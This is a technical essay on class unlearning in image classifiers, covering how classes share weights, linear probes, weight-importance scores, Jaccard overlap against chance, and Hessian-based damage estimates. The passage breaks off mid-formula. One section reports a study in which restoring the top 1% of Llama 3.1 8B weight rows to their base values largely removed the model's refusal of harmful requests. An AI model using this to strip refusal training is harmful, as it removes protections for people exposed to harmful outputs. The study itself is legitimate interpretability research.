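# Whether classes in a neural network share weights, and what that means for removing one of them

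## What it means for classes to share weights

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, or class, from a fixed list. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through many steps of simple arithmetic using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the network processes labelled pictures, and its weights are repeatedly adjusted to make the right labels more likely. Nobody decides in advance which weights will be used to recognize cats and which to recognize trucks, so a trained network may use the same ones for both. This matters when someone wants to remove one class, perhaps because a person has withdrawn consent to the use of their photographs, and keep the rest working.

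### A network with ten classes

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. Researchers often use it with ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights in 18 layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by its weights, adds up the results and passes on a new list, usually after setting negative values to zero. The numbers passed between layers are called activations, and each position in a list is called a neuron. The activations differ from picture to picture, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

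By the last layer ResNet-18 has boiled a picture *x* down to 512 activations, written φ(*x*). Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, write the whole classifier as

f(*x*) = Wφ(*x*) + b.

For CIFAR-10, the matrix W has ten rows of 512 weights, one row per class, and b holds ten biases, one per class. The score of class *k* is the dot product of its row and the activations, plus its bias, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. The cat row has no effect on the truck score. The rows and biases total 5,130 parameters, fewer than one in two thousand of the network's total, and only these belong to a single class by construction. The other parameters help compute the activations, which all ten scores use.

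A weight that feeds into a class's score may not matter for that score. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) measured how widely useful the earlier weights are. They split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, into two random halves and trained an eight-layer network on one half. Then they copied its first few layers into a new network, held those layers fixed, and trained the rest on the other half. With one or two copied layers, the new network did about as well as one trained entirely on that other half. So weights fitted to 500 classes also worked for 500 others without adjustment. This is less surprising given that first-layer weights respond to edges at various angles and blobs of colour.

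Accuracy dipped with three copied layers and fell further with four to seven. Part of that fall was unrelated to classes, since copying up to the middle layers also reduced accuracy when the copied layers came from a network trained on the *same* half. Neighbouring layers had adapted to each other in ways that the later layers could not relearn alone. Specialisation to the original classes accounted for most of the loss only when six or seven layers were copied.

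### Silencing a label

Suppose we want to remove the cat class, called the forget class, and keep the other nine, called the retained classes. The easiest way is to delete the cat row, after which the network can never output "cat".

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, got much the same effect with an even smaller change, subtracting 15 from the bias of one CIFAR-10 class. Accuracy on that class fell from 93.20% to 0.00%. Accuracy on the retained classes rose slightly, from 95.53% to 96.14%, because the network could no longer mistake their pictures for the forget class. The 512 activations for any given picture did not change, and adding 15 back would restore the class. Zheng and colleagues offer this as a warning about the usual tests, and they point out that anyone who inspects the last layer can also tell from the abnormally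 low bias which class is missing.

More elaborate methods can amount to the same thing. In *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning*, Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024) froze every layer but the last and trained that one to copy the original network's scores with the forget class removed. This took 6.2 seconds and beat five published methods on a common privacy test, which checks whether an outsider can tell that a picture was in the training data. Gao and colleagues reran seven published methods with only the last layer free to change. On CIFAR-10, all seven reduced accuracy on a single forget class to 0.01% or less and kept accuracy on the remaining classes between 93% and 94.5%. Methods seem to behave similarly even without this restriction. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) reports that, when the task was to forget 100 ImageNet classes, methods free to change every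 layer produced activations much like those of versions that could change only the last one.

"Removing a class" therefore has two meanings. Output-level forgetting concerns the labels and scores the network outputs, while representation-level forgetting concerns whether the activations inside it still distinguish the forget class from other classes.

### The retrained model as the standard

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training data from a finished model. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) defines class unlearning as the special case in which the data to remove are all the examples of one class. Those examples are called the forget set, and the rest of the training data is the retained set. The usual standard for unlearning is the retrained model, which is trained from scratch on the retained set alone. Retraining takes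 a lot of computation, so researchers try to edit the existing model until it resembles the retrained one.

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set out the formal version. Let A be the training procedure, D the full data, S the forget set and U the unlearning procedure. Then for every set R of possible weight settings,

Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ,

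and the same must hold with the two probabilities exchanged. Probabilities enter because training involves chance, so that two retrainings give two different networks. With ε and δ near zero, nobody could tell from the weights whether a network came from retraining or from unlearning.

This standard requires removing only what the network learned from the forget set alone. If the network can learn the same thing from other data, the retrained model has it too. Triantafillou and colleagues use "untraining" for undoing the influence of particular examples and reserve "unlearning" for removing the concept behind them. The two goals coincide when the forget set contains every training example of the concept, as it does in class unlearning. They also note that a general skill such as edge detection has no natural forget set, because a network can learn it from many kinds of pictures.

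Zero accuracy on the forget class doesn't guarantee that even the model's outputs match those of a model retrained without that class. If the forget class is cats, a retrained model shown a cat picture gives more probability to the classes that resemble cats. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny found that existing methods focus on the forget class's own probability and not on how the rest is distributed, which leaves a pattern that an attacker can detect.

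Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) prove in *Erased, but Not Gone* that a network can agree with the retrained model on every picture while its activations follow a different distribution. For example, multiplying the 512 activations by an invertible matrix and building the inverse into the last layer changes the activations but not the scores. This difference in activations doesn't show whether the network still holds information about cats. To test that, researchers need a measurement that is unaffected by such changes.

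### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the activations of a frozen network. Alain and Bengio introduced it under that name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). For activations *h* at some layer, the probe computes softmax(W*h* + b), where softmax turns scores into probabilities and W and b are the probe's own new weights. If the probe can pick out cats, the activations still separate cats from the rest, whatever the network's last layer does with them. Scrambling the activations in an invertible way makes no difference in principle, because the probe can learn to undo it.

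A high probe score needs a baseline, though, because layers with random weights can already make classes easier to separate. Alain and Bengio found that the layers of a small network for handwritten digits cut the probe's error from 8% to 2% before any training.

Gao and colleagues applied probes to CIFAR-10 networks after unlearning one class, with these average accuracies:

| Model | Retained classes, output | Forget class, output | Forget class, linear probe |
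|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98% | 93.98% | 94.02% |
| Retrained | 94.74% | 0.00% | 77.35% |
| Random-label | 92.93% | 0.00% | 92.49% |
| SalUn | 93.19% | 0.00% | 92.57% |
| SCRUB | 91.37% | 0.00% | 74.79% |
| NegGrad+ | 92.85% | 0.00% | 67.09% |

Random-label trains the network on images from the forget set with wrong labels, and SalUn does the same but changes only selected weights. SCRUB trains the network to differ from the original network's outputs on the forget set and match them elsewhere. NegGrad+ reverses training on the forget set while preserving performance on the retained set. Judged by the network's outputs, all four methods appear to remove the class perfectly, but after random-label or SalUn, a probe can still detect it almost as easily as before.

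The retrained network never received a picture of the forget class, yet a probe still identifies the class 77% of the time. *Forgotten but Recognizable* (Cai, Kim and Joo, 2026) reports the same effect on CIFAR-100, an image collection with a hundred classes. Probes identified the forget class 75.50% of the time in retrained models but only 4.61% in an untrained network, so random weights can't explain the result. Good features for telling ninety-nine classes apart also help distinguish the hundredth. Across the paper's settings, recovery was higher where the original model was more accurate.

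So under the retraining standard, only the excess over the retrained model counts as a failure. In the table, that excess is about 15 points for SalUn, while SCRUB and NegGrad+ have removed more than the standard requires. The excess varies between studies. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, used the same data and architecture and got 98.0% after SalUn and 91.8% after retraining. Their gap of about six points is smaller than the table's, probably because they trained and scored their probes differently.

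Cai and colleagues want a stricter standard, under which no newly trained classifier can recognise the forget class at all. Their example is a face-recognition service that gives customers its activations. Even a model retrained without a person's photographs would fail this standard, because a customer with a few pictures of that person could still use the activations to recognise them.

Leftover structure can also make a class quicker to relearn. Yong and colleagues trained networks on five pictures from the forget set and counted the passes over the data needed to reach 90% accuracy on the class. Networks treated with SSD, a method that shrinks weights important to the forget set, took 25 to 35 passes. Of ten retrained models, seven took 44 to 48 passes and three did not reach 90%.

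### Collateral damage

Removing the forget class can also cause collateral damage, a loss of performance on the retained classes. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026) lists this as a recurring limitation of existing methods. Yong and colleagues found an extreme case when they tested UNSIR, which uses noise to damage a network's ability to recognize the forget class and then repairs the network with retained data. Accuracy on the forget class fell to zero, and accuracy on the retained classes fell from 98.35% to 27.55%.

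This damage isn't necessarily due to shared weights. Gao and colleagues also ran UNSIR on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, with a retained accuracy of 91.84% and a forget accuracy of 0.48%. The same method on the same architecture can do severe damage or almost none depending on how someone runs it, so collateral damage alone is poor evidence that two classes are inseparable.

### Three senses of sharing

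People who say that two classes "share weights" may mean any of three things.

In the literal sense, two classes share weights when the same individual weights matter for both. If cats and trucks share a weight, setting it to zero makes the network worse at recognizing both. Switching off part of a network to see what changes is called ablation. Importance scores try to estimate the effect of removing each weight, for millions of weights at once.

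Classes can also share directions. A layer with 512 activations represents each picture as a point in a 512-dimensional space, and networks usually represent a feature (a property of the input) as a direction in that space, which corresponds to a particular combination of neurons. Two features share directions when their directions are not perpendicular. This is unavoidable when a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The question is whether one can erase the component along the cat direction without changing the component along the truck direction.

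Finally, two classes may rely on the same useful computation. *Zoom In*, an essay on the inner workings of image networks, describes a dog head assembled from eyes, snout, fur and tongue. A fur detector is useful for cats as well. If the dog class would need that detector even if cats had never been in the data, a model retrained without cats will have one too, and the retraining standard gives no reason to remove it. Shared features like this are also the most likely reason probes do so well on retrained models.

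Classes can share weights without sharing a useful computation. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons?* shows a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The cat and car classes both depend on that neuron and the weights that feed it, but as far as anyone can tell they have no useful computation in common. A network could also contain two separate fur detectors, one wired to cat and one to dog, in which case the classes would share a computation but no weights.

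Two classes can also depend on the same weights and still have separate directions in activation space, as a toy network with two neurons shows. Suppose a cat picture produces the activations (1, 1) and a truck picture produces (1, −1). Both classes depend on both neurons and the weights that feed them, so setting the first neuron to zero damages both equally, leaving (0, 1) and (0, −1). But the two directions are perpendicular, so the cat signal can be removed without changing the truck signal. Subtracting the mean of each picture's two activations from both of them turns the cat's activations into (0, 0) and leaves the truck's at (1, −1). The next layer's weights can incorporate this subtraction, so it is an ordinary weight edit.

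### The tempting inference

One could argue from measurements of weight importance that class A can't be removed without hurting class B. The weights that are important for A are also important for B, and removing A means changing those weights.

The premises are true of the toy network but the conclusion is false, so the argument is not valid as it stands. It infers from "switching these weights off would hurt B" that "any change to these weights that removes A would hurt B", which is a much stronger claim. It also doesn't specify what counts as removing A. If suppressing the label is enough, changing one bias will do it. The inference might still be a sound rule of thumb for representation-level forgetting in real networks. An unlearning method that follows gradients is not guaranteed to find the one harmless subtraction, and with millions of weights and many overlapping features, there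 may not be one.

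## Scoring a weight's importance for a class and measuring overlap

To measure how many weights two classes share, researchers score each weight's importance for each class, select the highest-scoring weights for each class, and count how many appear in both selections. The choice of score and the counting method can both change the result a great deal.

Most scores start from the loss, a number that is larger the more wrong the network is. For one picture it is usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct label. Write *w* for the list of all the weights and L_c(*w*) for the average loss over pictures of class *c*. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, an early paper on shrinking networks, defined the importance of a weight as the change in loss when someone deletes it. For one class, that is

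A_i(*c*) = L_c(*w* with *w*_i = 0) − L_c(*w*).

Computing the ablation score takes a separate run over the data for every weight. This was already too slow for one network with about 2,600 adjustable parameters. ResNet-18 has 11 million, so researchers use faster substitutes.

### Gradients and Fisher information

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight. Each slope ∂L_c/∂*w*_i gives the change in loss per unit of change in *w*_i, for a very small change. A single backward pass through the network computes all the slopes together, so the cheapest score is the size of the mean gradient:

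G_i(*c*) = |∂L_c/∂*w*_i|.

However, training pushes these slopes towards zero. If raising a weight increases the loss on one cat picture at a rate of 3 and reduces it on another at the same rate, the mean slope is zero, even though the loss on both pictures depends on the weight.

Comparing the forget class with all the retained classes together makes the problem worse. At an exact minimum of the training loss, the total gradient is zero, so for every weight the contributions of the forget class and the retained classes must cancel. The two lists of slopes then have opposite signs and proportional sizes, so ranking weights by size gives the same order for both, and the overlap would be complete for any network and any classes. Real training stops short of an exact minimum, so the measured overlap can be lower, but this cancellation may still cause some of it.

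Squaring each picture's slope before averaging prevents the cancellation. The result is the diagonal Fisher information,

F_i(*c*) = (1/*n*) Σ_k (∂ log *p*(*y*_k | *x*_k, *w*)/∂*w*_i)²,

where *x*_k is the *k*-th of *n* pictures and *y*_k its label. In the example above it equals 9. The full Fisher information is a matrix with an entry for every pair of weights, and this score keeps only the entries that pair a weight with itself. Unlearning methods often compare the scores for the forget set with those for other data, using a ratio, as Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, do, or a difference, as Liu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearning with Fisher Masking*, do.

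Fisher scores shrink when the network is confident, because the slope of −log *p* approaches zero as *p* approaches 1. If the network is more confident on ships than on cats, cats will tend to have higher scores, and a fixed threshold will select more weights for cats. Taking the same top fraction of weights for each class avoids this. Fisher scores also don't include the weight's own value, although deleting a weight of 0.001 changes little even when the slopes are steep. Le Cun and colleagues' approximation to the ablation score does include it, as ½h_ii*w*_i², where h_ii is the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight.

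For large language models, some researchers avoid gradients altogether. Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, looked for weights that matter for mathematics in English, German, French and Hindi. They scored the weight from neuron *j* to neuron *i* as

S_ij = Σ_k |W_ij| · ‖X_j^k‖,

the size of the weight times the size of the activations that reach it, summed over texts *k*. This score takes no account of what the rest of the network does with the signal. Its first factor is also the same for every topic, so a large weight tends to score highly for all of them. The researchers therefore removed from each language's mathematics mask the weights that were also important for general reading tasks.

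### Redundant weights

Ablation measures the effect of an actual deletion, but deleting weights one at a time can miss important weights when one can compensate for the loss of another. Suppose the cat output is min(1, *a* + *b*), where the weights *a* and *b* both equal 1. The output is 1, and deleting either weight leaves it unchanged, so both have an ablation score of zero. Deleting both reduces the output to 0. The gradient and Fisher scores are also zero, because a small change in *a* or *b* doesn't bring the sum below 1. Neither weight would be in the cat mask, so they wouldn't be counted as shared even if the dog class relied on them too.

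Testing every combination would solve this, but *n* components have 2^*n* combinations (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026, *Matryoshka Attribution*), so twenty components would need more than a million runs.

Integrated gradients is a remedy that takes less computation. It averages the slope for each weight along a path from the ablated state to the intact one, then multiplies that average by the total change in the weight. Here the path raises *a* and *b* together from 0 to 1. The slope for each weight is 1 until both reach ½, where their sum reaches the ceiling, and 0 after that. Each weight gets a score of ½, and the two scores add up to the full effect of deleting both.

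The results also depend on what replaces the removed part. Instead of setting it to zero, researchers often substitute the value it takes on a different input, which is called an interchange intervention. Arora and colleagues found that some gradient-based methods that did well with interchange interventions did much worse when the replacement was zero.

### Learning the scores

Scores can also come from optimisation. Matryoshka attribution learns one number *s*_i for each component, such as a neuron or a row of a weight matrix. All the scores start at zero, and each training step begins by drawing a random budget *k*, the number of components to keep. Every component then gets a keep-value

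α_i = σ(*s*_i + c_k),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the constant c_k makes the keep-values add up to *k*. The network runs with each component's output blended, α_i parts its own value and 1 − α_i parts a replacement value. A gradient step then adjusts the scores so that the components whose own values help most move up the ranking. Because the budget varies, the method produces a single ranking for all mask sizes, and the top 1% always lies inside the top 10%, like nested Matryoshka dolls.

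Most runs replace many components at least partly, so a redundant component's effect can show up when its duplicate is mostly replaced. Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of plain gradient descent, the method's expected scores are approximately a reweighted version of integrated gradients, shifted to average zero. Further training can improve on these scores.

To apply Matryoshka attribution to weights, they compared two versions of the language model Llama 3.1 8B: the instruction-tuned version, which refuses most harmful requests, and the base version it came from, which does not. They ranked rows of weights by how much restoring them to their base values would undo refusal. Restoring the top 1% raised the model's score for complying with harmful requests from 2.6 to 84.0, while its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 79.5% on school mathematics problems and from 74.7% to 71.7% at following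 instructions. Two sets of weights of the same size, meant to capture the same behaviour, can have very different side effects. When they instead chose 1% of the weights with expected gradients, a faster variant of integrated gradients, the compliance score rose to only 59.5 and accuracy at following instructions fell to 47.5%.

Learned scores have their own problem with redundancy. The standard version identifies components that are enough to preserve the behaviour. If two components do the same job and either is enough, the second may rank low once the first ranks high, but removing the behaviour requires removing both. Arora and colleagues also trained a version that replaces the top-ranked components instead of keeping them, and each version did better on the kind of test that matched its training. The replacement version is closer to what forgetting a class requires.

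The scores also depend on training settings, such as a small constant in the optimiser. In one experiment, the method ranked neurons already known to matter for arithmetic-like tasks near the top when this constant was 0.01, but did no better than chance when it was 0.00000001. At the smaller value, the early updates depend on the sign of each effect, not its size. So an attribution map depends on the scoring method and its settings as well as on the network and the class.

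### Jaccard overlap and chance

After scoring, researchers usually keep the top fraction *r* of the weights for each class. These weights form the mask for that class. The Jaccard overlap of two masks A and B is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of weights in both divided by the number in at least one. It runs from 0 for masks with nothing in common to 1 for identical masks.

Random masks overlap too. If each keeps a fraction *r* of the weights, a given weight is in both with probability *r*² and in at least one with probability 2*r* − *r*². With many weights, the expected overlap is therefore

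*r*² / (2*r* − *r*²) = *r* / (2 − *r*).

Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, proved that the general formula for chance overlap is *pq*/(*p* + *q* − *pq*), where *p* and *q* are the fractions of all items that each set contains. They were studying which species live in the same places, and they recommend subtracting the chance value from the measured one. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) applies the same baseline to networks with 95% of their weights removed, where chance overlap is 0.0256.

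If a study keeps half of the weights for each class (*r* = 0.5) and reports *J* = 0.40, the chance level for *J* is 1/3. For masks of equal size, the share of one mask's weights that are also in the other is 2*J*/(1 + *J*), here 0.8/1.4, or 57%. Chance would give 50%, so this is weak evidence of sharing. If each mask had kept 5% of the weights, the same *J* would still mean 57%, but chance would give only 5%.

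A significance test doesn't help much here because networks have so many weights. With *r* = 0.5 and 11 million independent weights, Chung and colleagues' formula gives J a standard deviation of about 0.0001 under chance. An overlap of 0.334 would then be highly significant, but too close to the chance level to matter in practice.

Masks of different sizes need a further correction. If one mask is twice the size of the other, J cannot exceed 0.5, even when the larger contains all of the smaller. Shomali and colleagues suggest this is one reason the mathematics masks for English and Hindi overlapped less than those for German and Hindi, since the English mask was the largest. Filtering also changes the overlap expected by chance. If each mask is a random fraction *p* of the weights, minus any that also fall in a second, independent random selection of the same size, the chance overlap is *p*(1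 − *p*)/(2 − *p*(1 − *p*)). At *p* = 0.5 this is 0.14, compared with 0.33 without filtering.

The measured overlap also depends on the size of the parts being compared. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that tasks overlap by 0.62 to 1.00 for large components of some language models under one scoring method, but by at most 0.19 for individual neurons, apart from one closely related pair of tasks.

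### Allowing for layers

The formula *r*/(2 − *r*) assumes that every weight has the same chance of selection, which is rarely true when researchers rank all of a network's weights together. *Signing the Supermask* (2022) used training to choose which weights to keep, and pruned over 99% of the weights in most layers but far fewer in the first ones. If the masks for two classes concentrate in the same small layer, they will overlap heavily even if the choice within each layer is random.

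If two random masks each keep 80 of the 100 weights in one layer and 20 of the 900 in another, they should share about 80 × 80/100 = 64 weights in the first layer and 20 × 20/900 = 0.4 in the second. J is then about 0.48, roughly nine times the chance level of 0.05 that the whole-network formula gives for masks that keep a tenth of the weights. An excess of this size between two classes would then reflect only that both have their high scores in the same layer.

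Researchers can correct for this by adding up the number of shared weights expected by chance in each layer. If the masks keep *a*_l and *b*_l of the *n*_l weights in layer *l*, random choice gives about Σ_l *a*_l*b*_l/*n*_l shared weights. Researchers can instead select the same fraction of weights in every layer, as Shomali and colleagues did before filtering, or report overlap separately for each layer, as *Routing the Lottery* (2026) does. *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?* (2020) compared the overlap between pruned masks with the overlap expected in each layer and found that a layer's size affected the results more than its position.

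Even a layer-by-layer baseline can be too low, because the weights leaving a neuron that is never active score low for every class, so all the masks exclude them. Scores computed from a limited number of pictures are also noisy, which limits how high the measured overlap can be. Comparing two masks for the same class, computed from different pictures, would show that limit.

### What overlap predicts about damage

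Suppose now that someone edits the weights to remove the forget class, changing each weight *w*_i by δ_i. Let L_r be the average loss on the retained classes. For a small edit,

change in L_r ≈ Σ_i *g*_iδ_i + ½ Σ_i Σ_j δ_i H_ij δ_j.

Here *g*_i is the slope of the retained loss for weight *i*. The Hessian matrix H holds the curvature, and its entry H_ij measures how fast the slope for weight *i* changes as weight *j* changes. The slopes are close to zero near a trained optimum, provided the network fits the retained classes well. The damage is then about ½δᵀHδ, or half of (update × curvature × update).

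Le Cun and colleagues simplified this further. Even their small network had a Hessian with 6.5 million entries, so they kept only the diagonal, which gives

change in L_r ≈ ½ Σ_i H_ii δ_i².

If the Hessian is diagonal, overlap is a valid basis for inferring damage to the retained classes. An edit confined to the forget class's mask can damage them only through weights that also matter for them, and the total damage is a sum over those shared weights. At a minimum of the loss, the diagonal entries are never negative, so changing one shared weight cannot offset the damage from changing another.

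In their experiments, the diagonal formula predicted the loss well until they had deleted about 800 weights, roughly 30%. After that the prediction became inaccurate, partly because they had left out the off-diagonal Hessian entries. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, found that those entries were large in every problem they examined. They tested a nine-weight network that computed whether exactly one of two inputs was on. The diagonal formula selected a weight the network needed, and retraining the remaining weights after deleting it did not repair the damage. Using the full Hessian, Hassibi and Stork deleted a different weight, adjusted the others to compensate, and got zero error without retraining.

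The size of an individual weight still carries some information about curvature. *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods* (2025) found that the largest weights in a network overlap with the directions in which the loss curves most, much more than randomly chosen weights would. This makes scores for single weights a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't show that the Hessian is diagonal.

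Hassibi and Stork also show what the missing entries mean. For a network with one output, trained with squared error to fit its data closely, H is approximately the average of *X*_k*X*_kᵀ, where *X*_k is the gradient of the output on example *k*. The damage formula then becomes

½ × average of (*X*_k · δ)².

To first order, the edit δ changes the output on example *k* by *X*_k · δ. The damage is therefore zero when the edit changes no retained output, which is possible even if it changes every weight.

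### Complete overlap, clean removal

The toy network with two neurons has a counterpart with two weights, *w* = (3, 1), and output *w* · *x*. The output is 3 + 1 = 4 for the retained input (1, 1) and 3 − 1 = 2 for the forget input (1, −1). These outputs are also the targets, and the loss is half the squared error.

| | Retained input (1, 1) | Forget input (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output with weights (3, 1) | 4 | 2 |
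| Fisher scores of the two weights | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Loss after deleting the first weight | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Loss after deleting the second weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output with weights (2, 2) | 4 | 0 |

Liu and colleagues note that in a linear model like this, the diagonal Fisher score of a weight is its average squared input. Every input here is 1 or −1, so both weights get the same score for both inputs. Ablation ranks the first weight higher, but it also gives each weight the same score for both inputs. The Jaccard overlap is therefore 1 with either score, whatever fraction of the weights a researcher keeps. A ratio or difference of the two inputs' attribution maps wouldn't single out either weight for editing.

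Yet changing the weights from (3, 1) to (2, 2) takes the forget output from 2 to 0 and leaves the retained output at 4. The edit is δ = (−1, 1), and all four entries of the retained curvature matrix are 1. The diagonal entries contribute ½(1 + 1) = 1 to the predicted loss increase, and the off-diagonal entries contribute ½(−1 − 1) = −1, so the total is zero. For the forget input, the off-diagonal entries are −1, so they contribute 1 and the total is 2. The diagonal formula omits the off-diagonal entries, so it predicts an increase of 1 for both inputs.

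Changing only one weight would not have worked. Lowering the first weight to 1 also takes the forget output to 0, but it reduces the retained output to 2. Raising the second weight to 3 takes the forget output to 0 as well, but it increases the retained output to 6. The clean removal requires changing both weights so that the effects cancel in the retained output and add up in the forget output.

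Adding a second retained input, (1, 0), with output 3 makes clean removal impossible. The forget input equals 2 × (1, 0) − (1, 1), so as long as the retained outputs stay at 3 and 4, the forget output must be 2 × 3 − 4 = 2. Yet by the usual measure, (1, 0) overlaps less with the forget input than (1, 1) does, because it doesn't use the second weight.

So clean removal can be possible even when the overlap is complete, and partial overlap does not guarantee it. It requires a forget direction that cannot be built by combining the retained ones. The directions do not have to be perpendicular, but the required edit grows as the forget direction gets closer to a combination of the others.

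If a weight's retained curvature H_ii is exactly zero at a minimum, every other entry in its row of the Hessian is zero too, so a small change to the weight does no damage to the retained classes, to second order. Masks that don't overlap are weaker evidence than zero curvature, because a weight just below the cutoff for a retained class can still matter for that class. Large changes can do harm even where the curvature is zero, as deleting both redundant weights did.

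### What gradient cosine adds

Gradient cosine compares whole gradients, signs included, and so captures some of what masks leave out. For forget gradient *g*_f and retained gradient *g*_r it is

cos = (*g*_f · *g*_r) / (‖*g*_f‖ ‖*g*_r‖).

A small step η*g*_f in the weights, taken to raise the forget loss, changes the retained loss by about η(*g*_f · *g*_r). The step harms the retained classes if the cosine between the two gradients is positive, helps them if it is negative, and has no effect to first order if it is zero. In the two-weight example, the gradients of the two outputs are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their cosine is zero, which correctly reflects that the outputs can change independently, even though the Jaccard overlap is 1.

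The cosine between loss gradients has the same problem as the mean-gradient score. At an exact minimum of the training loss, the average forget gradient and the average retained gradient point in opposite directions, so their cosine is −1 whatever the classes are. Using gradients of the outputs instead avoids this problem.

Averaging the retained gradients can still hide damage. Suppose the retained inputs are (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the forget input is again (1, −1). The average retained gradient is (1.5, 1.5), and its cosine with the forget gradient is zero. But changing the weights from (3, 1) to (2, 2) lowers the first retained output from 7 to 6 and raises the second from 5 to 6. A better test would subtract from the forget gradient everything that can be built from the individual retained gradients and measure how much is left, which in this example is nothing.

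## How much classes and topics overlap in trained networks

Several measurements of overlap between classes come from software engineers who wanted to split trained classifiers into reusable parts, not make them forget anything. Someone who only needed to recognise cats and ships could then take those two parts of a ten-class classifier and leave the other eight. Each part, or module, is a copy of the network that keeps only the weights in one class's mask and predicts whether a picture belongs to that class.

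### Cutting a classifier into modules

Rangeet Pan and Hridesh Rajan did this in 2020 for networks in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. In *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021), they adapted the method to convolutional networks such as ResNet. To build a cat module, they ran the training pictures of cats through the network and removed every neuron that stayed at zero or below for all of them. The resulting module classified every picture as a cat because it had lost the parts that recognised anything else. Pan and Rajan therefore ran about the same number of pictures from the other classes through the network and put back some of the neurons that those pictures activated.

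Both steps increase overlap. The first keeps a neuron in the cat module if it responds even weakly to a single cat picture, and the second adds neurons because other classes use them.

*Modularizing while Training* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports that modules from Pan and Rajan's original method keep 76.21% of the weights. Any two modules of that size must share at least 52.42% of the network's weights, whatever their classes, because their sizes add up to 152.42% of the network. Two random sets of the same size would share 58% of all the weights on average (0.7621²), and their Jaccard overlap would be 0.62.

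The Jaccard values for these modules are hard to interpret. *Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition* (Kingetsu, Kobayashi and Suzuki, 2021) lists averages from 0.43 to 0.78 for three versions of the original method, on small networks that classify handwritten digits or items of clothing. These fall on both sides of 0.62, the overlap expected by chance between two modules that each keep 76.21% of the weights. Two modules of that size can't have an overlap below 0.52, so the averages below 0.52 must come from smaller modules, which have a lower chance level. It's also unclear what the values compare. Kingetsu and colleagues present them as overlaps between modules, but Pan and Rajan (2021) describe the index in the earlier work as a comparison between each module and the whole network. Because a module is part of the network, that version of the index is just the fraction of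 the network that the module keeps. Pan and Rajan's 2021 averages, 0.50 to 0.64, are of this second kind, so they don't measure sharing between classes.

A later method, CNNSplitter, gives clearer numbers. Qi, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Reusing Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition*, describe how it selects whole convolution kernels. A kernel is a small group of weights that slides across the picture and responds wherever it meets a particular local pattern. A common network called VGG-16 has 4,224 kernels, which allows 2^4224 possible modules for each class. CNNSplitter cuts this down by grouping kernels of similar importance, and then runs a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and mutates the best candidates. It rates a set of modules by

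fitness = α × accuracy + (1 − α) × average Jaccard distance,

where the Jaccard distance between two modules is 1 − *J* and α is about 0.9. The search therefore gives some reward for modules that differ.

The modules keep 56.76% of the kernels on average. The table below shows the overlaps Qi and colleagues report between modules, and the last column shows the overlap expected by chance for modules of that size. SimCNN and ResCNN are small convolutional networks, and SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

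| Network and data | Kernels kept | Jaccard overlap | Chance overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCNN, CIFAR-10 | 61.96% | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| ResCNN, CIFAR-10 | 58.26% | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| ResCNN, SVHN | 54.03% | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Average of four networks | 56.76% | 0.58 | 0.40 |

On average, about 73% of one module's kernels are also in another module, compared with the 57% expected by chance. They overlap this much even though the search favors modules that differ.

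Part of the excess overlap may arise because modules keep more kernels in some layers than in others. CNNSplitter starts its search from modules that lose 10% to 50% of the kernels in layers where removal hurts accuracy, and 50% to 90% in the others. If half of all kernels were in layers that keep 70% and half were in layers that keep 30%, two random modules would have a Jaccard overlap of 0.41, compared with the 0.33 that the whole-network formula gives for modules that keep half of the kernels.

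The same team's second method, GradSplitter, produces smaller modules than CNNSplitter. It learns which kernels to keep by gradient descent, with a penalty on the number kept, and trains a small new output layer for each module. Its modules keep 36.88% of the kernels, and recombining them lowers accuracy by 0.58 percentage points on average. So more than a third of the kernels in a typical CNNSplitter module were unnecessary, at least when a new output layer can compensate. Two modules of the smaller size could have no kernels in common, but ten must share some, because together they add up to 3.7 times the whole network, so the average kernel is in nearly four of them.

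### One class, many possible modules

Kingetsu and colleagues wanted the opposite of what CNNSplitter's search rewards. Someone who combines a cat module and a ship module has to store every weight that is in either, so the combination is smallest when both modules use the same weights. Their method freezes the network's weights, learns a score for each weight and class, and keeps the top-scoring fraction. To the usual classification loss for class *c* it can add the term

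(α/*n*) Σ_i |*s*_i(*c*) − *s̄*_i|,

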